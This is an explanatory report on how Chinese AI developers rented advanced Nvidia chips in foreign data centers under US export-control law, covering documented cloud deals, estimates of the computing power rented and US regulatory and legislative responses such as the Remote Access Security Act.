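# How Chinese AI firms use restricted chips abroad: cloud rental, foreign data centers and US export controls

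## Why could Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. For the next four years, US law in most cases let Chinese companies use the same chips over a network if the machines were outside China and belonged to someone else. Lawyers call using a chip from another location remote access. Providers sell it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which they rent out computing power, storage or networking and customers run their own software on it. Most of the rentals that became public in those years were lawful at the time. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 has changed the law on remote access.

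The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which goods, software and technology need a license to be sent abroad. The EAR also cover foreign-made items with enough US content and certain items that foreign producers make with US technology, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's guide for cloud companies. Chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore fall under US rules wherever they go.

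BIS first restricted AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised the controls, it repeated its reasoning that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to train such models for military advantage. The 2022 controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard processors for training large models. The revision, effective 17 November 2023, also covered the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for Chinese buyers with slower links between chips. BIS grades chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

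Sending a restricted chip to China requires a license, and under the 2023 rule BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The same applied to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened this somewhat by introducing case-by-case review for exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than the company's newer Blackwell line.

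A developer needs many of these chips to train an advanced model. If training takes 10^25 arithmetic operations and one chip performs 10^15 a second, a single chip would need about 317 years. A thousand chips would need about four months at full speed, but chips in a cluster run well below full speed because they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. A developer who wants to finish sooner therefore needs several thousand, and the largest models take far more than 10^25 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a trade-law bulletin, describes large clusters of advanced chips as necessary for training the most advanced models. A Chinese company that cannot import that many chips can still train such a model if someone with a cluster gives it remote access.

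### No shipment, no export

The EAR regulate movements of items. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. A license requirement has to apply to one of these events, and BIS had taken the view since 2009 that selling computing time was none of them.

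The view that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR comes from BIS's reply to a company that asked in October 2008 how the rules applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing. These were then fairly new services in which customers ran programs on distant machines. In an advisory opinion dated 13 January, BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computational capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." A provider that also sends the customer controlled software or an unpublished manual does export those items. BIS added that the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Nor would the provider ordinarily be the exporter of any results the customer took away, because the customer was the main beneficiary of that export.

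BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user who runs a program on an American server without downloading it sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. The opinion concerned programs, not chips, but it expressly followed the 2009 letter, and lawyers have treated it as a reaffirmation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not go without a license.

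Suppose a Malaysian company orders several thousand Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement beyond China to most countries in three of the EAR's groups of concern, but not to Malaysia, so the company can import the chips without a license. (The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide, but BIS never enforced it.) The company then signs a contract with an AI developer in Beijing, whose engineers log in, upload their data and code, train a model and download it. The chips stay in Malaysia and still belong to the Malaysian company, and under the 2009 reasoning, the service it sold needs no license.

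The Beijing developer could also have rented from a data center in Texas. According to Latham & Watkins, the chip rules generally did not prevent users in countries of concern from accessing processors in the United States, or in any other country where the chips could be sent without a license. With a Texas data center, BIS would not even have an earlier shipment abroad to regulate.

A few letters were a weak legal basis for a worldwide rental business. Latham & Watkins points out that the opinions were tied to particular facts, dealt more with the duties of cloud providers than with those of users, and were never meant as a complete set of rules. The company that wrote in 2008 described groups of loosely connected machines and said it could not see what its customers ran on them. An owner who leases thousands of chips to a single AI developer knows much more than that, and BIS had warned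 that different facts might lead to different obligations. But the 2009 answer rested mainly on the fact that nothing is sent to the customer, which is true however many chips are rented.

BIS also seems to have doubted that it could already require a license for remote access. In its 2023 rule, it raised the concern that China could use rented cloud infrastructure (IaaS) to undermine the chip controls, and it asked the public how to address the training of large models on rented machines, according to *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. BIS would have had less reason to ask if it had been confident that it could already require a license. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it explicit authority over remote access.

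The 2009 letter also hints at how BIS could restrict cloud users through conditions on the hardware. The EAR's license exception APP let companies ship certain computers without applying for a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS held that this condition still applied when a computer's new owner used it to sell cloud services. The condition lapsed only where jobs were spread across so many systems that nobody could tell which one a user had reached. Conditions on access can therefore stay with a chip exported under a license or license exception. For example, recent terms for H200-class exports to China, printed in the Federal Register, require the recipient to screen its customers rigorously to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A chip that went to Malaysia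 with no license requirement carried no such terms.

### Buying through a subsidiary

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a license if a Chinese company wants to own a cluster in Malaysia rather than rent one. This rule is often called the headquarters test. It treats a company as Chinese if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the unit placing the order is registered elsewhere. The test also applies to companies headquartered in Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. CSET considered Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad the most worrying route, and thought the test had already dealt with it. Under the test, a data center in Malaysia with a Chinese parent needed a license for its chips, while an identical, locally owned one did not, even if both served only Chinese customers.

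For about a year, many in the industry were unsure whether the test still applied. BIS had originally placed the requirement in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls that depend on who will receive an item. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6, as part of a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes uncertainty in the industry on this point.

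On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement for firms with Chinese headquarters applied everywhere outside the United States. The promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered this requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), moving the requirement from § 744.23 to § 742.6 did have one lasting effect. Under § 744.23, an exporter broke the rule only if it knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-headquartered firm. Liability under § 742.6 is strict, so a seller can be in breach even if it never discovered that the buyer had a Chinese parent.

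BIS treated chips already in place more leniently. The guidance did not require bona fide data center operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them "until further notice", provided the operators' activities otherwise complied with the EAR. The EAR normally forbid anyone to keep dealing in an item they know to be the subject of a violation. Hogan Lovells read the passage as suggesting that operators who had received chips without a valid license would not breach that ban by continuing to run them. The passage gave no similar assurance to the sellers of the chips.

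It is unclear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year when the license requirement was in doubt. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters they bought hundreds of thousands, but this is one unnamed person's estimate. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already notified it of the license requirement by letter. If so, the doubt would have mattered mainly to other sellers, such as server makers and resellers, that had no such letter.

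Smuggling differs from renting chips or buying them through a subsidiary because a smuggler brings the chips into China without the required license, for example by naming a false end user and then forwarding the shipment. Export lawyers call this diversion. BIS issued separate guidance on the two subjects in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes one document on spotting chips bound for China and another on chips used to train AI models. When a Beijing company rents from a Malaysian owner, the chips stay where the seller lawfully sent them. A subsidiary that bought chips without a license broke the rules as BIS reads them, even if the chips never left Malaysia, but it did not need to hide where they were.

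### Limits that already applied to rental

Some export controls could still apply to a cloud provider whose service fell outside the EAR's rules on shipments. Some apply to any "US person", whatever the item involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone on US soil. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that a US person needed a license to provide computing power if they knew it would directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the license requirement could apply even if the provider had no proof. Treasury sanctions could also forbid service to particular countries or persons.

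BIS brought these ideas to AI training in 2025. In a policy statement of 13 May, presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, BIS (2025) named activities that may need a license when the training is for a company with its headquarters in China or another D:5 country:

- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them for the training;
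- transferring chips that a provider already holds, where the new user will do the training;
- any support or service by a US person that may assist the training.

The license requirement also applied only if the party knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or user. A contract to train a shopping assistant or a general chatbot did not meet this condition unless there was some sign of a military purpose. The statement was therefore narrower than the concern behind the chip controls, which is that a capable model can have military uses whatever its developer built it for.

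The statement did increase the checking that a careful provider had to do. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the May 2025 papers are guidance, not regulations, but that they raise what BIS expects companies to find out. BIS told exporters not to "self-blind", meaning avoid learning inconvenient facts. Its companion advice on diversion, summarized in Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, called for extra review of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because a site of that size could give a country of concern enough computing power to train AI models. BIS also warned foreign companies that training models that could support such uses might put them on the Entity List, its list of parties to whom exports need a special license, even if they had broken no rule.

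Ordinary commercial rental therefore needed no license on the usual reading of the law. BIS may not accept that reading for every past contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users. Before the rule took effect, the usual reading put a Chinese AI developer seeking restricted chips in the following legal position.

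| Case | Where the chips are | Legal position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer imports the chips | China | The exporter needed a license from October 2022. BIS presumed denial, but from January 2026 reviewed H200-class chips case by case. |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | Malaysia, with a Chinese parent as ultimate owner | The seller needed a license from November 2023, with a presumption of denial. Exporters doubted this from May 2025 until BIS confirmed it on 31 May 2026. |
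| The developer rents from a Malaysian owner | Malaysia, with a local owner | The rental needed no license, unless a party covered by the May 2025 statement knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. |
| The developer rents inside the United States | United States | The chips were never exported, so the rental needed no license. The US provider still needed one for knowingly supporting weapons or military-intelligence work. |

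## How have Chinese firms used chips abroad, and on what scale?

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers came to train a model on them and take it home. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article whose sources were people involved in the plans and a corporate registry document. They did not name the developer, so outsiders cannot ask it to confirm the account.

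The 60 drives together held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Some secondary reports give 4.8 petabytes, which is 60 times too high because it counts 80 terabytes for every drive. The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months, which implies a fairly slow connection. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at a steady 100 megabits a second and about a week at a gigabit a second. The engineers took home only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

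The developer had used the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly. Late that year the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs; the year before, they had carried them in a single piece of luggage. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and on the usual reading of the law, renting them there needed no US license, although these precautions resemble those of smugglers.

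Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It said that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions but that circumventing export controls was illegal, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune. In a statement quoted in The Vibes' *Zero tolerance*, the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act. The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, later said that the ministry had found no evidence of AI chip smuggling so far and was still investigating, according to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*. His statement concerned smuggling and did not settle whether the rental had broken any Malaysian rule.

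### From cloud accounts to whole clusters

A Chinese company can open an account with an American cloud provider and use its servers in a third country. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both offered Nvidia chips outside China to Chinese customers, including AI startups. It also found that many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were open to Chinese customers.

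Known purchases of cloud computing by Chinese organizations vary widely in size. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with A100 and H100 chips, which it reached through an intermediary, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for one eight-chip server for about seven weeks. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Seeking access did not always lead to a purchase. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that was developing its own language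 model, considered an Amazon purchase similar to Shenzhen University's but did not make it, according to 3DTested.

The big developers have leased capacity from operators in Southeast Asia to train their leading models. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models there. According to OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, two people with direct knowledge told the newspaper that this training had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* identifies the models as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao and the operators as non-Chinese companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but quotes no confirmation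 from either developer. Summaries of the report also differ on the hardware. Tom's Hardware describes high-end chips, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, which has only a fraction of an H100's computing power.

Later reports named some of the companies that supply chips to Chinese firms abroad. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance had gained access to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, through a Malaysian provider called Aolani Cloud, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and ByteDance wanted the new cluster for research and development, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). Bloomberg's account of Alibaba's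 arrangement is based on documents, which makes it firmer than one that relies on unnamed people. The documents show Alibaba using chips in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under US investigation for possible diversion. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Neither company commented.

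Sometimes an operator builds a cluster with one customer in mind. Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024, bought Blackwell chips for sites in Osaka and Sydney. It has more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 chips. Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips* reports that the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Tencent, which deals with Datasection through a third party. *Barron's* also named Tencent, citing one person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection described the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers." Asked about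 Tencent, its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. The Carnegie Endowment slightly overstates the deal by describing it as access to 15,000 B200s, since the contracts cover only part of a fleet that also includes the newer B300.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, got access to a smaller cluster in Indonesia. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the hardware in November 2025. Nvidia sold it to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat placed the order after securing INF Tech as a customer, according to the newspaper's sources. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304, consistent with the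 reported figure of about 2,300. The chips are in Jakarta, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation*, which relays these details, says they "made their way to China." Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. However, Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent.

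Even a cluster of this size is enough for serious training. A Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 2,304 of them running at 40 percent of full speed would complete 10^25 operations in about seven weeks.

By 2026 Chinese developers were in talks to use systems with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Rubin was not yet in wide use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* reports the talks, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, but names no signed contract.

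In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then publicly accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same kind of hardware remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The two accusations differ legally, because remote access was generally lawful at the time. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. It also treats Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese firms can legally access Blackwell chips, but benchmark scores cannot show where a model was trained or on which chips.

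DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban and continued to train inside China instead of depending on leased data centers abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the Alibaba and ByteDance leases.

### Estimates of the total

Published estimates of the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad are reliable to a rough order of magnitude at best. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, gives the most detailed estimate, with a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Analysts convert chips into this unit by dividing their peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. Capacity rented abroad would thus supply more than a third, ahead of domestic chips (about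 904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggled chips (452,000).

ChinaTalk's figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The author gave each known or suspected source of rented capacity a range of possible sizes, and the simulation repeatedly drew a random value from each range and added up the values. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, adds the most uncertainty. The other inputs are Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, for which the author used tender documents and press reports. A multiplier then allows for undiscovered rentals.

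The simulation measures how uncertain the total is if the ranges are right, but it cannot test the ranges, and the multiplier has to be a guess. The author acknowledges that new facts can change such results a lot. In a separate simulation of smuggling, news of a single case raised the median from 240,000 to 312,000.

Few of the documented deals have a firm chip count. If all 15,000 of Datasection's chips are included, they and INF Tech's 2,304 total roughly 43,000 H100-equivalents, about 4 percent of ChinaTalk's median. The rest of the median depends on clusters whose size or Chinese share is less certain. Some of the capacity is open to other customers, so the figure describes what Chinese firms could access more than what they used.

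*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) sets upper and lower bounds instead. King's upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. She subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that run no cloud business, which left about 16 million, and then the capacity reserved for leading US AI labs, which left about 11 million. Further sorting of the smaller buyers left 9 million that anyone could rent. Her lower bound of 670,000 comes from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. Her main conclusion is that nobody knows the true number. Her lower bound is fairly close to ChinaTalk's median, but this is weak confirmation because both rely heavily on the same press coverage.

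ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, which starts from demand and reaches a similar total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino calculated that answering users' requests and similar work would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumes that deployed chips do useful work only 55 percent of the time, so this requires about 431,000, and he adds about 128,000 for dedicated training. These two items make up only a fifth of his total, so the match with the first article depends on his further allowances. Even a reliable total would not show how much of it Chinese firms rent.

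Epoch AI, which tracks the world's AI chips, excludes rented offshore capacity from its totals for China, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, likewise traced restricted chips that had physically reached China. BIS gave no figure for remote use when it announced its new rule in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

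Figures for Southeast Asia's data center boom do not show how much capacity Chinese firms use, because they cover tenants of every nationality. Huang and Lin cite an estimate of nearly 2,000 megawatts of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in mid-2025. They also report that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April of that year, more than in all of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the new capacity to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. None of the four major American cloud providers, which have the best information, would tell ChinaTalk what percentage of their computing power served Chinese-headquartered firms.

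### What renting costs the tenant

Datasection's contracts give a rough price for renting chips. In July 2025 it agreed to buy 5,000 B200s for $272 million, supported by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million, according to a news item on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the customer has all 5,000 chips around the clock, it pays about $3.09 per chip-hour. Over three years it pays roughly one and a half times the price of the hardware without owning any of it, though that money also has to cover Datasection's electricity, staff and building costs.

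Zuhair's article on Tencent cites a Bernstein Research analyst who thought Chinese firms might keep renting Blackwell chips even if they could buy the slower H200 at home.

Tenants also have less control than owners. Insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that renting Blackwell chips had been costly and operationally awkward. According to Tom's Hardware's article on the Rubin talks, the likely problems are limited allocations, queues, and little freedom to adapt the system to a particular model. A developer that cannot get enough chips in one place must train a smaller model or run fewer experiments. Leasing a large cluster outright reduces these problems, and the Datasection contracts suggest that some developers can do so.

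ChinaTalk's first article makes the stronger claim that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably rules out large-scale training on rented chips abroad. A reader objected that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were the bigger barrier, and the author replied that both mattered. The reader has the better case on latency, because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training but do so inside the data center, while engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and check results. Delay would matter much more if a developer split one training run between distant sites. The reports on Alibaba and ByteDance also describe large-scale training on rented chips abroad.

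Chinese law bars private data from leaving the country, according to Tom's Hardware's article on Alibaba and ByteDance, so a developer must do any refining on Chinese users' data in China. It can still train the base model abroad on other material, bring back the parameters and run the finished model in China on domestic chips. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, described the same cycle to Asia Times: "you can export your data to train your model. Then you import it back." The developer in the Malaysian case spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and training program because its engineers knew that major changes would be difficult once the drives had left China.

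A tenant can also lose access altogether, even with a five- or seven-year reservation, because it depends on an owner who needs Nvidia's chips and the US government's tolerance. Some investors anticipated this risk from the start. Adam Ooi, who put $5 million into a fund that leases servers in Malaysia, told Huang and Lin that the managers had urged speed "before the rules tighten up." In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). A month later, some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*).

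## What did the United States try before November 2026, and what was the case against it?

The first detailed US plan to regulate cloud rental targeted hackers more than AI developers. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule that would require American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the text of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and move to new ones before investigators catch up.

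The proposal drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and on two executive orders. President Trump signed Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It called for identity checks and for powers to restrict abusive customers. President Biden's Order 14110, of October 2023, added reports on AI training and duties for foreign resellers. Emergency powers can cover a service directly, so Commerce did not have to rely on export control law or argue that renting out a chip was an export.

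Each provider would have had to run a customer identification program that collected every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and login IP addresses. The provider would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it. It would have had to keep these records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

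Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from an American cloud and sell it on, would have had to meet the same standard. An American provider that learned a reseller was failing to do so would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they knew that a foreign customer could use their service to train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, and to identify the customer and the training run. Commerce left the technical threshold for such models to a later notice.

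The order allowed the government to stop a customer only through "special measures." If an investigation found evidence of significant malicious cyber activity, the Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a foreign jurisdiction. Training a commercial language model would not normally count as such activity.

For most Chinese AI developers, the rule would have created a record of the rental without preventing it. Shenzhen University reached Amazon's chips through an intermediary. If that intermediary was reselling Amazon's capacity, Amazon would have had to make the intermediary identify the university, but could still have served the university. The Malaysian data center where four engineers brought their hard drives would have had no duties under the rule unless it resold an American cloud service. The rule applied to US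 persons, and Commerce expressly excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries.

Commerce had already received 21 comments on an outline it published in September 2021. Most commenters expected the rule to burden providers, and some doubted that it would work, because capable hackers can get around identity checks. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to clouds headquartered abroad. BIS responded by letting providers fit their checks to the risk and apply for exemptions if they followed good security practices. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The range was wide because it did not know how many telecommunications resellers also resold cloud services.

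Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the mandate for the AI training reports and reseller programs. Order 13984 still supported identity checks, record-keeping and special measures, but no final rule appears to have followed. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action was still calling for know-your-customer duties on cloud providers (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The same month, two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

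### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its final week in office, in January 2025. The rule would have covered the foreign-owned data centers that the KYC proposal left out, by limiting how many advanced chips they could import. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, would each have received an allotment of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would have used roughly 12 percent of Indonesia's allotment.

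Large American cloud companies could exceed the national allotments if they obtained a special authorization, which required them to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than a quarter in countries outside the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. These limits would have let American companies keep building in Southeast Asia while most of the world's capacity stayed under closer US supervision.

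The caps limited the supply of chips in a country, regardless of who rented them. A Chinese tenant could have competed for a smaller pool in Malaysia or rented chips in Japan or Australia. Both were in the allied group, and Datasection later put the chips that Tencent reportedly uses there. But a worldwide license requirement would also have let BIS set conditions on remote access through the licenses. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the rule's steps toward restricting cloud access as limited.

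On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, complained in the House eight months later that the administration had dropped the rule without putting a new framework in its place. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

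### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress meanwhile worked on closing the underlying legal gap. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers but does not mention remote access. The House bill, printed with its floor debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add remote access to that list throughout the statute. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is a separate and much narrower bill.

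| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, persons under their jurisdiction, and companies located or headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there |
| What the user reaches | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of specifically controlled goods, software and technology |
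| By what means | Any network connection | IaaS |
| From where | Anywhere other than the item's location | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Risk the Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | The use "has demonstrated" such a risk |
| How long the power lasts | No end date | Ten years |

Both bills would let BIS require a license for remote access, much as it does for a shipment. They would also extend ECRA's penalties to users and providers, including up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. The House definition covers even negligent access but does not lower the state of mind prosecutors must prove in a criminal case. Neither bill would ban any rental immediately, because the Secretary would first have to find a serious risk and BIS would have to write regulations. The House version would require Commerce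 to keep two congressional committees informed but would not give them a veto.

Even some supporters confused the two versions. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from China and three other countries. That limit appears in the Senate bill but not in the text the House was debating, which would let BIS regulate a French customer too. The Senate bill also gives examples of dangerous uses, such as training a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build. The Secretary could still act on risks not listed, but a company challenging a rule would have more grounds for its case than under the House text.

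FDD Action, which supports the bill, says BIS has no authority to require a license when a foreign developer remotely trains a model on controlled chips. Tan, an analyst, says BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to the licenses under which they receive chips, but had not historically done so. The two accounts are largely compatible, because BIS can attach such conditions only where the chips require a license, whereas the bill would cover the rental itself, whether the data center is in Malaysia or Texas.

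The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 51 to 0. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill went to the Senate Banking Committee.

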